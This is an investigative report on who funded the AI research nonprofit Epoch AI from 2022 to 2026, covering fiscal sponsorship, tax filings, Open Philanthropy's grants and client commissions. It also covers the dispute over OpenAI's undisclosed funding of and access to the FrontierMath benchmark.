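# Who funded Epoch AI, 2022–2025, and what the money paid for

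## How did Epoch AI begin, and when did it become independent of Rethink Priorities?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on artificial intelligence, builds benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do) and forecasts how fast the field will advance. Seven people launched it in April 2022: Jaime Sevilla (who became its director), Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. In its founding announcement, Epoch AI said it aimed to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. Earlier that year, the group had published a dataset on the computing power behind more than 100 machine learning models, which The Economist and the OECD had featured.

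Epoch spent its first years as a project inside Rethink Priorities, a US charity that researches animal welfare, global health and AI policy. Until early 2025, most of what Epoch received and spent went through the charity's accounts, which makes its funding harder to trace. The source of the money matters because central banks, newspapers and AI companies now use Epoch's figures, and some of the donors and clients who pay for the work have their own interests in AI.

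### How the sponsorship worked

In this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives money, employs staff and files accounts for a project, usually for a fee.

In 2022, Epoch was not a charity and could not take a tax-exempt grant. A funder such as Open Philanthropy, which has given Epoch most of its money (and took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025), could instead give the grant to Rethink Priorities, which accepted it on Epoch's behalf, held the money and did the accounting. Rethink Priorities also legally employed the people Epoch hired, through its American or British entity or, in other countries, through an outside firm that employs people for foreign organisations. In its call for new projects, Rethink Priorities told applicants that they would sign a sponsorship agreement and follow its employment practices, including its conflict of interest policy.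 Sevilla and Besiroglu ran the research, but Rethink Priorities' board was legally responsible for the money.

As the sponsor, Rethink Priorities also filed the tax return. Most US charities must publish an annual return, the Form 990, which covers the whole legal entity. Rethink Priorities' totals therefore included Epoch's grants and salaries without showing them separately.

### What it cost

Epoch's impact report for 2022 contains a budget for October 2023 to September 2024, and that budget gives the price of sponsorship.

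| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Direct costs that Epoch still had to fund | $1,943,682 |
| Sponsor's fee, 26% of those costs | $505,357 |
| Margin, 8% of costs and fee together | $195,924 |
| Total request to donors | $2,644,963 |

The sponsor's fee is 26% of the direct costs, or 19% of the total request. Out of every $100 donated towards this request, a little over $73 would have paid for Epoch's direct costs, $19 for the sponsor's services and a little over $7 for the margin. These are planned amounts, and Rethink Priorities' returns do not separately list what it actually charged Epoch.

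Some sponsors charge far less than 26%. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity* lists the fees of a Rethink Priorities namesake, a different sponsor, as 7% of the first $200,000, 3.5% of the next $800,000 and 2% of anything beyond $1 million. On a grant the size of Epoch's request, that comes to about $75,000, or 15% of the fee Epoch had budgeted. But the two fees probably covered different services, since a 2% rate would pay for little more than receiving money and passing it on.

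Epoch was buying something like an outsourced operations department. Staff at Rethink Priorities, its sponsor, handled tax and legal compliance, payroll and benefits, and helped with recruitment. The charity set up a Special Projects team for this work in July 2022. By the end of 2023, the team had completed seven hiring rounds for sponsored projects, brought 71 people on board and made 20 visa applications, according to the text of the charity's return for 2023 in Impala's *Rethink Priorities*. Those figures cover every project, and Epoch's share is unknown.

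Greig and Fargo's *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* includes a testimonial for Rethink Priorities in which Sevilla credited the team with saving Epoch "hundreds of hours of work" and wrote that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without it. The testimonial appears in an advertisement for the service, so it deserves some skepticism, but the claim about hiring is specific and plausible for a group that had started with seven people.

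The fee may have made less sense as Epoch grew. The planned amount would have covered about six salaries of $80,000, the pay for the best-paid roles in the 2022 announcement, before taxes and benefits. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide by a member of the Special Projects team for founders in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which both organisations drew support, says that an organisation needing more than a few full-time operations staff may get less out of a sponsor because it can hire its own specialists. Epoch had 21 full-time staff in 2025, so its departure fits that pattern, though cost may not have been the reason it left.

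### When Epoch left

The separation happened in stages, and the paperwork for the new organisation came well before the actual move.

Rethink Priorities' 2023 tax return lists Epoch among the projects it sponsored or incubated, along with the AI safety group Apollo Research and several others.

In 2024, Epoch had its own corporation but was still sponsored by Rethink Priorities. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024), a company filing dated 2 December, shows that Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc. already existed as a Delaware corporation, with Besiroglu as chief executive, Maria de la Lama as secretary and chief financial officer, Sevilla as treasurer and Tom Davidson as vice president. Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers calendar year 2024, again lists Epoch as a sponsored project and shows Besiroglu and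 Sevilla each working 40 hours a week on Rethink Priorities' payroll.

In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) wrote that it "spun out from its fiscal sponsor" early that year and began operating as an independent nonprofit with its own board. It gave no day or month. Early 2025 is a better date for Epoch's independence than 2024, when the corporation came into existence, because Rethink Priorities still employed Epoch's leaders and handled nearly all of Epoch's money until the spin-out.

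The board had four members as of January 2026: Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, Sevilla and de la Lama. Davidson and Cotra have both worked at Open Philanthropy. Davidson was there in 2022, when the founding announcement named him as one of Epoch's two advisers. Cotra was a researcher there in 2020, when she wrote a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Epoch's report does not give the board members' past employers or appointment dates, so it does not show whether either still worked at Open Philanthropy when they joined the board.

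Epoch's director and the person who had been its secretary and chief financial officer in December 2024 held the other two seats. Every board member therefore had a tie to Epoch's management or to its largest funder. Small nonprofits often start out this way, but in leaving its sponsor, Epoch replaced a board that oversaw many unrelated projects with one made up of people close to Epoch.

### What the tax returns show

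The new corporation's first return is a Form 990-EZ, the short version for charities with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets. Siviq, which republishes such filings, reproduces the form's fields on its page *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*. De la Lama signed the return on 17 November 2025, the last possible day for a 2024 return with an extension.

On the form, the corporation reported 2024 revenue of $180,010, made up of $80,010 in contributions and $100,000 in program service revenue (payment for work). It spent $84,231, of which $51,115 went to independent contractors and the rest to expenses such as travel, meals, software and venue hire. It started the year with nothing and ended it with $95,779 and no debts. Its four officers were unpaid and reported working between one and four hours a week.

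The $100,000 seems to have come from a single client. To test how widely a charity's support is spread, one schedule of the return requires the charity to subtract the part of each payer's total above $5,000. The corporation subtracted $95,000, and would have subtracted less if two large clients had split the $100,000. The return does not identify the client.

None of this seems to describe the Epoch that was publishing research in 2024. According to its review of 2025, Epoch raised $10.3 million that year and spent $5 million, up 40% and 70% from 2024. It must therefore have raised about $7 million and spent about $3 million in 2024. The corporation's return shows less than 3% of either amount.

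The sponsorship explains most of the gap. Open Philanthropy's April 2024 grant, for instance, was over $4 million, so it cannot be in a return that lists $80,010 of contributions. Rethink Priorities also paid salaries. In 2024 Besiroglu earned nothing from the corporation and $207,277 from Rethink Priorities, the highest pay listed in the sponsor's return and well above its chief executive's. Sevilla's pay there was $133,489.

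The new corporation could file the short form partly because most of its grant from Rethink Priorities evidently did not arrive in 2024. Rethink Priorities reported granting it $3,080,000 that year for "research", which was probably the unspent money it had been holding for Epoch. Receiving all of it in 2024 would have made the corporation far too big for the short form. At the end of December, Rethink Priorities' balance sheet listed $3,103,764 in grants promised but not yet paid. Subtracting its $103,764 grant to the University of California that year leaves exactly $3,000,000, which suggests that Rethink Priorities had paid Epoch $80,000 and still owed it the other $3 million.

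The corporation kept its books on a cash basis, counting money only when it arrived, so a $3 million debt does not appear in its return. The $80,000 matches its contributions to within $10. Those contributions could also have come from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists an $80,000 grant from Sentinel Bio in September 2024. The two sums could be the same money, if Sentinel Bio paid the sponsor and the sponsor passed it on.

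The returns for earlier years contain much less about Epoch. ProPublica's *Rethink Priorities* lists the charity's revenue as $12.8 million and its expenses as $7.7 million in 2022, and $20.9 million and $14.3 million in 2023. Neither year has a separate line for Epoch, and no Epoch employee appears among the best-paid staff.

Epoch's budget for 2023 can't be worked out from these documents by subtraction either. Rethink Priorities (2023) expected to spend about $11.4 million on its own work that year, not counting Epoch and the other special projects, and put spending by the projects it supported at $5.1 million. These add up to $16.5 million, about $2 million more than the total on the tax return. Part of the difference may be spending by the charity's separate British company, or by projects whose money the charity never held.

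The 2024 return lists $6.4 million in direct costs for all supported projects. If Epoch spent about $3 million, it accounted for nearly half of that and was by a clear margin the largest of the ten projects the team supported that year, unless Apollo Research was of similar size. Special Projects had become Rethink Priorities' biggest program, at $9.7 million, and almost a third of that was the parting grant to Epoch.

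The 2025 return will be the first to cover a full year of Epoch's own finances. With an extension, it was due on 16 November 2026, but no public copy had turned up by early December. If the $3 million from Rethink Priorities arrived in 2025, the corporation will have to report it as income for that year, even though donors gave the money to Rethink Priorities earlier.

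## How much of Epoch AI's money came from Open Philanthropy?

Open Philanthropy gave Epoch almost $21.8 million between June 2022 and April 2025. That is about 93% of the donations with published amounts that Epoch received up to the end of 2025, and roughly 83% of all the money it raised, including client fees. According to Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles records of AI safety funding, Open Philanthropy's main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

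Epoch AI gives these dates and amounts for the grants on its funding page:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
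| **Total** | **$21,773,611** | |

Almost 99% of this was general support, which Epoch could spend on any of its work. The $70,000 was for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch also counts the $188,558 as general support, but Open Philanthropy earmarked it for Epoch's "worldview investigations" related to AI. Open Philanthropy uses that term for research on the big questions behind its grantmaking.

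### One grant for two years of work

At the end of its first year, Epoch had 13 staff, many of them part-time, and essentially one source of money, the June 2022 grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records the grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

In its *2022 impact report*, Epoch AI asked donors for $6.07 million over two years: its $2.64 million budget for the year from October 2023, and $3.42 million for the year after. Epoch revised these figures on 14 February 2023, after it received some donations and its budget forecast changed.

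Two months later Open Philanthropy gave $6,922,565, about $850,000 (14%) more than Epoch's public request for both years. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the extra money in its summary of the grant.

Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* says the organisation raised over $7 million that year, enough to cover its expenses through September 2025. That was unusual security for a young organisation, but it probably also made fundraising harder, because Epoch could no longer tell other donors that its existing work depended on them. New gifts would pay for growth or go into reserves.

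### Who else gave?

Epoch lists seven other donors for the period.

| Donor | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | March 2023 | $100,000 | General support |
| Sentinel Bio | September 2024 | $80,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| Jaan Tallinn | January 2025 | $600,000 | General support |
| Likith Govindaiah | January 2025 | $400,000 | General support |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | January 2025 | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
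| Sentinel Bio | September 2025 | $85,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| Girish Sastry | December 2025 | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| Schmidt Sciences | December 2025 | Not stated | Pilot for FrontierMath: Open Problems |
| **Total with stated amounts** | | **$1,565,000** | |

Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the largest of these donors, but his gift was less than 3% of the listed total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises much of his giving, lists the gift as $600,000 for Epoch's general support, paid to Epoch's sponsor, Rethink Priorities.

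The fund lists Tallinn's gift under 2024, while Epoch dates it to January 2025. Both could be right, because Tallinn gave through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts. He could have recommended the gift late in 2024 and the charity could have paid it in January. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. Longterm Wiki dates his gift to December 2024, while Epoch dates it to January 2025.

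The smaller donors gave Epoch less freedom over how to spend its grants than Open Philanthropy did. Among grants with stated amounts, about 30% of the smaller donors' money was for a named project, compared with about 1% of Open Philanthropy's.

It also isn't always clear who counts as a donor. An earlier version of Epoch AI's funding page, *Our Funding*, listed Sentinel Bio as a collaborator alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no amount. The page now lists Sentinel Bio as a donor. Leaving out Sentinel Bio's $165,000 would raise Open Philanthropy's share of donations by less than one percentage point.

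### Why the share is 93% or 83%

The higher figure, 93.3%, is Open Philanthropy's share of all listed donations that have an amount ($21,773,611 of $23,338,611). It excludes fees from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other clients, because Epoch names its clients but doesn't publish what they paid.

The lower figure, about 83%, is Open Philanthropy's grants as a share of the totals in Epoch's annual reports. Those totals add up to about $26.3 million over the four years and include money from clients as well as donors.

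| Year | Total raised | From Open Philanthropy, by Epoch's dates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $2 million | $1.96 million | Nearly all |
| 2023 | Over $7 million | $7.11 million | Nearly all |
| 2024 | $7 million | $4.13 million | 59% |
| 2025 | $10.3 million | $8.57 million | 83% |

The listed donations fall about $3 million short of the annual totals. Client fees probably make up most of the difference, along with the Schmidt Sciences grant and gifts under $70,000, which Epoch doesn't list.

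Open Philanthropy's share of Epoch's money is better estimated at 83%, but that figure is less precise than it looks because Epoch rounds its totals. The 40% growth Epoch reported for 2025 would put its 2024 total closer to $7.4 million than $7 million. With that total and the exact sum of the gifts listed for 2023, the share is closer to 81%.

The yearly shares are even less reliable. Epoch seems to count a grant in full in the year it is awarded, even when the money is meant to last two years or more. Open Philanthropy's share fell to 59% in 2024, but Epoch was still partly funded that year by Open Philanthropy's large grant from April 2023, so other funders didn't necessarily pay for 41% of the year's work.

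Sources other than Open Philanthropy, including clients, provided about $4.5 million from 2022 through 2025, less than the $5 million Epoch spent in 2025 alone.

### When did Open Philanthropy award the $4.13 million?

Epoch dates this grant to April 2024. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists exactly the same amount but dates the award to February 2025. It describes the grant as two years of general support, following earlier support in April 2023.

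The ten-month difference affects the yearly shares and means that one grant may be counted twice. If Open Philanthropy made the award in February 2025, the $8.5 million that Epoch lists two months later might be a larger version of the same grant.

Epoch's annual totals allow a test:

| Assumption | Listed donations in 2024 (total raised: $7 million) | Listed donations in 2025 (total raised: $10.3 million) |
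|---|---|---|
| Epoch's date, two separate grants | $4.2 million | $10.0 million |
| Good Ventures' date, two separate grants | $0.1 million | $14.1 million |
| Good Ventures' date, the $8.5 million includes the $4.13 million | $0.1 million | $10.0 million |

Only Epoch's date fits the figures for both years. If Good Ventures' date were right and the two grants were separate, donors would have given Epoch almost $4 million more in 2025 than it says it raised from all sources.

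Treating the smaller grant as part of the larger one makes the 2025 figures add up but leaves $6.9 million unexplained in 2024. Moving Tallinn's and Aschenbrenner's gifts back to 2024 would still leave about $6.1 million unexplained. Clients would have had to pay that much in a year when Epoch AI spent $3 million in total, and its *2024 Impact Report* put its typical project at between $100,000 and $1 million.

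There were probably two separate grants, and Epoch's date is the better one for comparing years. The earlier version of Epoch's funding page weakly supports this, because it listed the $4.13 million under April 2024 and did not yet include the $8.5 million.

The dates and totals in this test both come from Epoch, so the test can show that Epoch's figures agree with each other but not when Open Philanthropy signed anything. No Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures page on the $8.5 million grant has been found, so the evidence for that grant is Epoch's own list. If the two grants did overlap, Open Philanthropy's total would drop to $17.6 million. Its share of listed donations would barely change, at 92%, but its share of all money raised would fall to about 67%.

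The reason for Good Ventures' later date is unclear. One guess is that Open Philanthropy promised the money in April 2024 and completed the formal award in February 2025, around the time Epoch left its sponsor.

### Looking for other funders

Epoch AI already saw this dependence as a problem in its report for 2023, where it set a goal of finding one or two additional funders "to solidify the independence and continuity of the organization". It was applying for a grant from the US National Science Foundation and had started a sponsored project with Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI. It was also open to more commissioned work.

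The AI Index became a client. No National Science Foundation grant appears on Epoch's list of funders, so the application presumably failed or Epoch dropped it.

Epoch AI made its next appeal, a much bigger one, in its report for 2024. It asked for up to $10 million over two years and said it wanted new funders who would "diversify our support base". It named AI labs, computing companies and foundations as examples of the partners it wanted.

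The gifts that Epoch dates between January and April 2025 total $9.77 million, nearly the appeal's whole two-year target. Open Philanthropy gave 88% of that. Tallinn, Govindaiah and Aschenbrenner gave the remaining $1.2 million. Tallinn's half of the remainder may have had little to do with the appeal, because it came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee, which chooses groups to support without taking applications.

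Epoch also sought donations from the public through Manifund. Manifund's *Epoch AI* lists five donations to the fundraising page, of $25 to $5,000 each, totaling $5,975. Aschenbrenner's $200,000 went to a different project on the same site.

One comment on Manifund helps explain the low total. A regrantor, someone who gives away other people's money through the site, praised Epoch's work at length and wanted it to have as much funding as it could use well. But they gave only "a token amount", saying Epoch was outside their area of expertise, and encouraged others to donate. Donors who assume that someone better placed will give are relying on the largest funder, which did fund Epoch.

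In January 2026 Epoch AI asked donors for money again. It wanted $3 million for a more ambitious version of its plans and said it could make good use of another $10 million. Donors could fund smaller projects, such as three-month studies of training data or of how widely people use AI. Larger gifts would pay for work such as extending its satellite tracking of data centers to China.

### What the dependence became in 2026

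Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, gave Epoch AI $26.1 million in 2026, twice the $13 million that Epoch had mentioned in January. Epoch lists $2,740,000 in March for a public tracker of data centers, $600,000 in July for computing, and $22,732,096 in October for general support. The October grant alone is larger than all six grants from 2022 to 2025 combined.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a grant of similar size, $36 million, to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving also funds.

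Epoch's list has a new institution for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $195,000 in May and $451,000 in October, for a total of $646,000. Epoch had been seeking an additional funder since 2023, but the fund attributes $542,000 of this money to Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Good Ventures, and the other $104,000 to Tallinn.

The Moskovitz money differs somewhat from another Coefficient Giving grant, since the fund's own changing group of independent assessors recommends who gets money and how much. A second set of people therefore reviewed Epoch favorably. But if Moskovitz stopped giving to AI causes, Epoch would probably lose both sources of funding.

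Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz gave all but $104,000 (0.4%) of the $26.7 million in donations that Epoch lists for 2026, and Tallinn gave the rest. Client fees would lower their combined share of all money raised, but Epoch has not yet published a total for the year. Fees would have to be large, about $5.3 million, to bring that share back down to 83%.

### How much has Epoch saved?

In 2024 and 2025 combined, Epoch raised about $17.3 million and spent about $8 million. The remaining $9.3 million would cover about 22 months at the 2025 rate of spending, not counting any money left from 2022 and 2023.

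Some of the $9.3 million may have been promised but not yet paid, and Open Philanthropy meant the $4.13 million to last two years. Still, a lack of money does not seem to have limited Epoch in 2025. Epoch had planned to reach 27 full-time employees by the end of that year if its fundraising succeeded. The fundraising succeeded, but Epoch finished the year with 21.

The 2026 grants would cover more than five years of Epoch's spending at the 2025 rate. But if spending kept rising by 70% a year, as it did in 2025, those grants and the earlier $9.3 million together would run out around the middle of 2028.

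Epoch AI discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would give it more to spend "in scenarios when our work matters most". The shares should rise if AI advances quickly, when more people would need good data on AI, and Epoch would lose money if the industry disappoints, when its work would be less urgent. The drawback is that Epoch has a financial interest in the success of companies whose progress it measures.

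Epoch does not say on its funding page how much it has invested or in which companies. The new corporation can't have held much before 2025, since its tax return on Siviq shows less than $100,000 in assets at the end of 2024. Yet Epoch already disclosed stock investments on an earlier version of the page, which appears to date from early 2025 because it lists gifts from January but not the $8.5 million grant from April. Either Rethink Priorities held investments on Epoch's behalf, or Epoch began buying shares soon after it became independent.

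## What did companies and governments pay Epoch AI to do?

Epoch AI's second source of income is clients, who pay it for research, benchmarks, tests of AI models and advice. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations and described all of them.

| What the client bought | Clients in 2025 | Commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | OpenAI; METR | 2 |
| Model evaluations | xAI; Google DeepMind | 2 |
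| Reports and data analysis | Google DeepMind (two); EPRI; AI Index; Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | 5 |
| Advice | UK AI Security Institute; EU AI Office; Bridgewater; Sequoia | 4 |

AI developers bought five of the 13 engagements. The full count may be a little higher, because Epoch AI also lists 2025 software evaluations for a company called Blitzy on its funding page and says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

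Epoch does not publish individual fees, and its annual totals are little help in estimating them. Subtracting the listed donations from the $10.3 million it raised in 2025 leaves about $345,000. Even if clients paid all of that, it would average less than $27,000 per commission, far below the $100,000 at the bottom of Epoch's typical range. The same subtraction for 2024 leaves about $2.8 million. Epoch's 2024 total probably includes the full value of some long contracts, or some of the gifts it dates to January 2025.

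### What the clients got

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, funded a benchmark of long software tasks. This appears to be MirrorCode, which Epoch AI described in a podcast and in which an AI has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation, without seeing the source code. Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024, but Epoch does not name its subject.

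xAI and Google paid Epoch to test the mathematical ability of their models. Epoch disclosed the payment in both reports and said it had kept editorial control. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* called some of xAI's performance charts misleading, partly because xAI had let the model run computer code in school competitions meant to be done by hand. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gave Google's model record scores but also reported that it repeatedly cited mathematical papers that did not exist or did not contain the stated results.

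Google DeepMind's largest published commission is probably "AI in 2030", a report on what happens if companies keep using more computing power to train AI. Epoch concluded in its summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, that the growth in computing power would probably last until 2030. By then, the computing clusters used to train leading models would cost over $100 billion, and training would need gigawatts of electricity. Epoch expected AI assistants to raise productivity by 10–20% on tasks in many scientific fields.

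That conclusion suits a company investing heavily in AI. But Epoch AI had already reached a similar one in a 2024 report, and it named no sponsor for that report in its review of the year. Google DeepMind may simply have hired researchers whose views it already knew.

Google DeepMind also commissioned a paper on how to put scores from different benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch built its public Capabilities Index on the method, and a Google DeepMind researcher says the company uses it on internal models.

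Three other clients paid for data work. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, commissioned a report on how much power AI training needs. Stanford's AI Index paid for work on the cost of AI development. ARIA, a British government research funder, paid for an analysis of successive generations of AI chips. It received a short private report, and Epoch published the data behind it.

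The advice is much harder to assess. Epoch says it can't always publish its work for governments on sensitive topics. Its funding page lists consultations for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024 and 2025, and for the investment firm Bridgewater in 2025 and 2026. Sequoia Capital Global Equities, another investment firm, bought research on trends in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. Epoch dates its work for the EU AI Office to 2026 on its funding page but includes it in its account of 2025.

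### What did OpenAI buy?

FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned, is Epoch's most disputed work. It is a benchmark of original mathematics problems with short answers, often whole numbers, that a computer can check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch kept the problems unpublished to try to stop models from learning the answers in training.

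Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI. The main source for the terms is Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a January 2025 statement. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

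The price OpenAI paid for the benchmark is unknown. A commenter on the forum LessWrong used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems at $300 to $1,000 each, but OpenAI commissioned 300, so the real cost may have been towards the lower end. OpenAI could still have paid more than the benchmark cost to make.

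OpenAI later commissioned a harder set, Tier 4, which Epoch delivered in 2025. It has 50 research-level problems. Epoch has made 2 public and withholds 20 from OpenAI.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total problems | 300 | 50 |
| OpenAI has the problem and the solution | 247 | 30 |
| OpenAI has only the problem | 53 | 0 |
| OpenAI has neither | 0 | 20 |

OpenAI has 30 Tier 4 problems, including the two public ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, of the other 48, OpenAI has 28 with solutions and Epoch withholds 20.

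### When did OpenAI's role become public?

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI either, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by one of Epoch's contractors.

On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and said the model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. The fifth version of the paper came out the same day, with a line thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The Decoder reported that Epoch had signed an agreement not to reveal the funding before the o3 announcement.

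Epoch says it asked OpenAI for permission to disclose before the November launch but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could have delayed the launch until OpenAI answered.

Even in December, Epoch did not reveal that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, confirmed it in January 2025 in a reply to the contractor's post. Epoch published the ownership terms later that month.

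More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. Epoch had told them to keep their work secret and not to discuss it by email. The contractor believed most of them thought that only Epoch would run the benchmark and that the answers would stay fully private. But one contributor, commenting on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, wrote that it had been clear from the beginning to anyone "reading between the lines" that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. This person had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it.

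Epoch's accounts of what it told contributors differ slightly, but by both accounts it did not tell all of them about OpenAI's funding. Besiroglu wrote in January 2025 that Epoch had told some mathematicians it had funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab. Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) that Epoch had disclosed the relationship with OpenAI only to contributors who explicitly asked.

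Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. OpenAI insisted on keeping its name secret, but Epoch conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was paying.

### Why access matters for a score

A company with the solutions could train its model on them, and the model would score well by remembering answers. Besiroglu said OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to do this.

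Access can also help a developer that doesn't train on the problems. AI developers try many versions of a model and keep the one that works best. A hard, reliable test that they can run at any time makes that choice easier, and choosing versions by their FrontierMath scores could also raise the final score. OpenAI was the only company with access, so its rivals could not do this.

OpenAI denied doing either. In a timeline of the dispute, the forum user bruce quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company downloaded FrontierMath long after finalizing o3's training data, and looked at the scores only after choosing the final version. That would rule out both kinds of advantage for o3, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

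A holdout set is meant to show whether a model has memorised solutions, since a model that has should do worse on problems whose solutions its developer never had. In January 2025, Besiroglu described the holdout as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, the mathematician Epoch had hired for the project in September 2024 (according to Scientific American), said the team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was honest, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

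The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this holdout was an illusion because OpenAI would still receive the questions. It could pay mathematicians to solve them. Romer has a point, because the cost of solving about 50 problems, most of which take an expert hours or days, would be trivial for OpenAI. The holdout protects against careless use of the solutions but wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat.

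Tier 4 fixes that weakness by withholding the questions too. A smaller one remains because testing a model on a company's servers requires sending the company the questions, which it could record.

The results so far show no clear sign of cheating. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 and 52% of the others. On Tier 4, it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against cheating, because Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so a gap of less than roughly 15 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance.

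Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch did test it. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 came third in Epoch's results, where the best model scored between 15% and 19%, so o3 fell short of the 25% OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch said OpenAI's higher scores might be due to more computing power, extra tools or voting among many answers.

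### Would Epoch's current rules have prevented this?

Epoch now publishes the questions it asks before accepting a client. It wants full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it prefers work it can release publicly. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donations don't subsidise companies. It also promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access. Epoch added the question about editorial independence after Sevilla published an earlier version of the list in June 2025.

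For benchmarks, Epoch made further promises in 2025 about ownership, access and what it tells contributors.

| What went wrong with FrontierMath | Would a current rule have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Epoch launched it without naming OpenAI | Yes. Epoch plans not to release a benchmark without naming its funders |
| Most contributors didn't know who was paying | Yes. Epoch promises to tell all of them before they take part |
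| OpenAI's access stayed secret after its funding became public | Yes. Epoch promises to disclose data access |
| Only OpenAI had access | Yes, for new benchmarks. Epoch promises to keep ownership and treat AI companies equally |
| OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal | No. Epoch has published no rule requiring a written promise |

The rules on price and public outputs would have made no difference, since FrontierMath's results were public and its price was never the issue. It is less clear whether the rule on editorial independence would have. Epoch was free to publish any score, but it could not say who had paid for the test. If Epoch takes its commitment to speak "transparently and freely" literally, it should now refuse a contract with a similar secrecy clause.

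The rule on ownership came too late to cover Tier 4, the harder problems OpenAI had already commissioned by January 2025. In June, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems would have been better in writing, but perhaps not by much. A LessWrong commenter urged Epoch to get a written version, and one contributor replied that this might not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone would check whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

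### The 2026 audit

Epoch's client list includes a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI but gives no terms or price. The audit was probably part of a large correction to FrontierMath that year. In May, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

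If this was the audit, OpenAI paid for corrections to a test used to evaluate its own models. Its rivals probably benefited too, because errors in the answer key lower the score of any model that gives the right answer. It would still be useful to know who decided which problems to remove, and whether OpenAI saw any of the held-out ones. The errors also weaken the comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, which Epoch tested on the uncorrected version.

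### Should Epoch take money from AI companies?

Critics of the FrontierMath deal targeted both OpenAI and Epoch. The AI researcher Gary Marcus attacked OpenAI's presentation of o3 and demanded that the company explain its arrangement with Epoch (Meyer 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Several LessWrong commenters blamed Epoch. One did not object to the money or to OpenAI's access, but wrote that people would stop trusting Epoch because it had concealed both.

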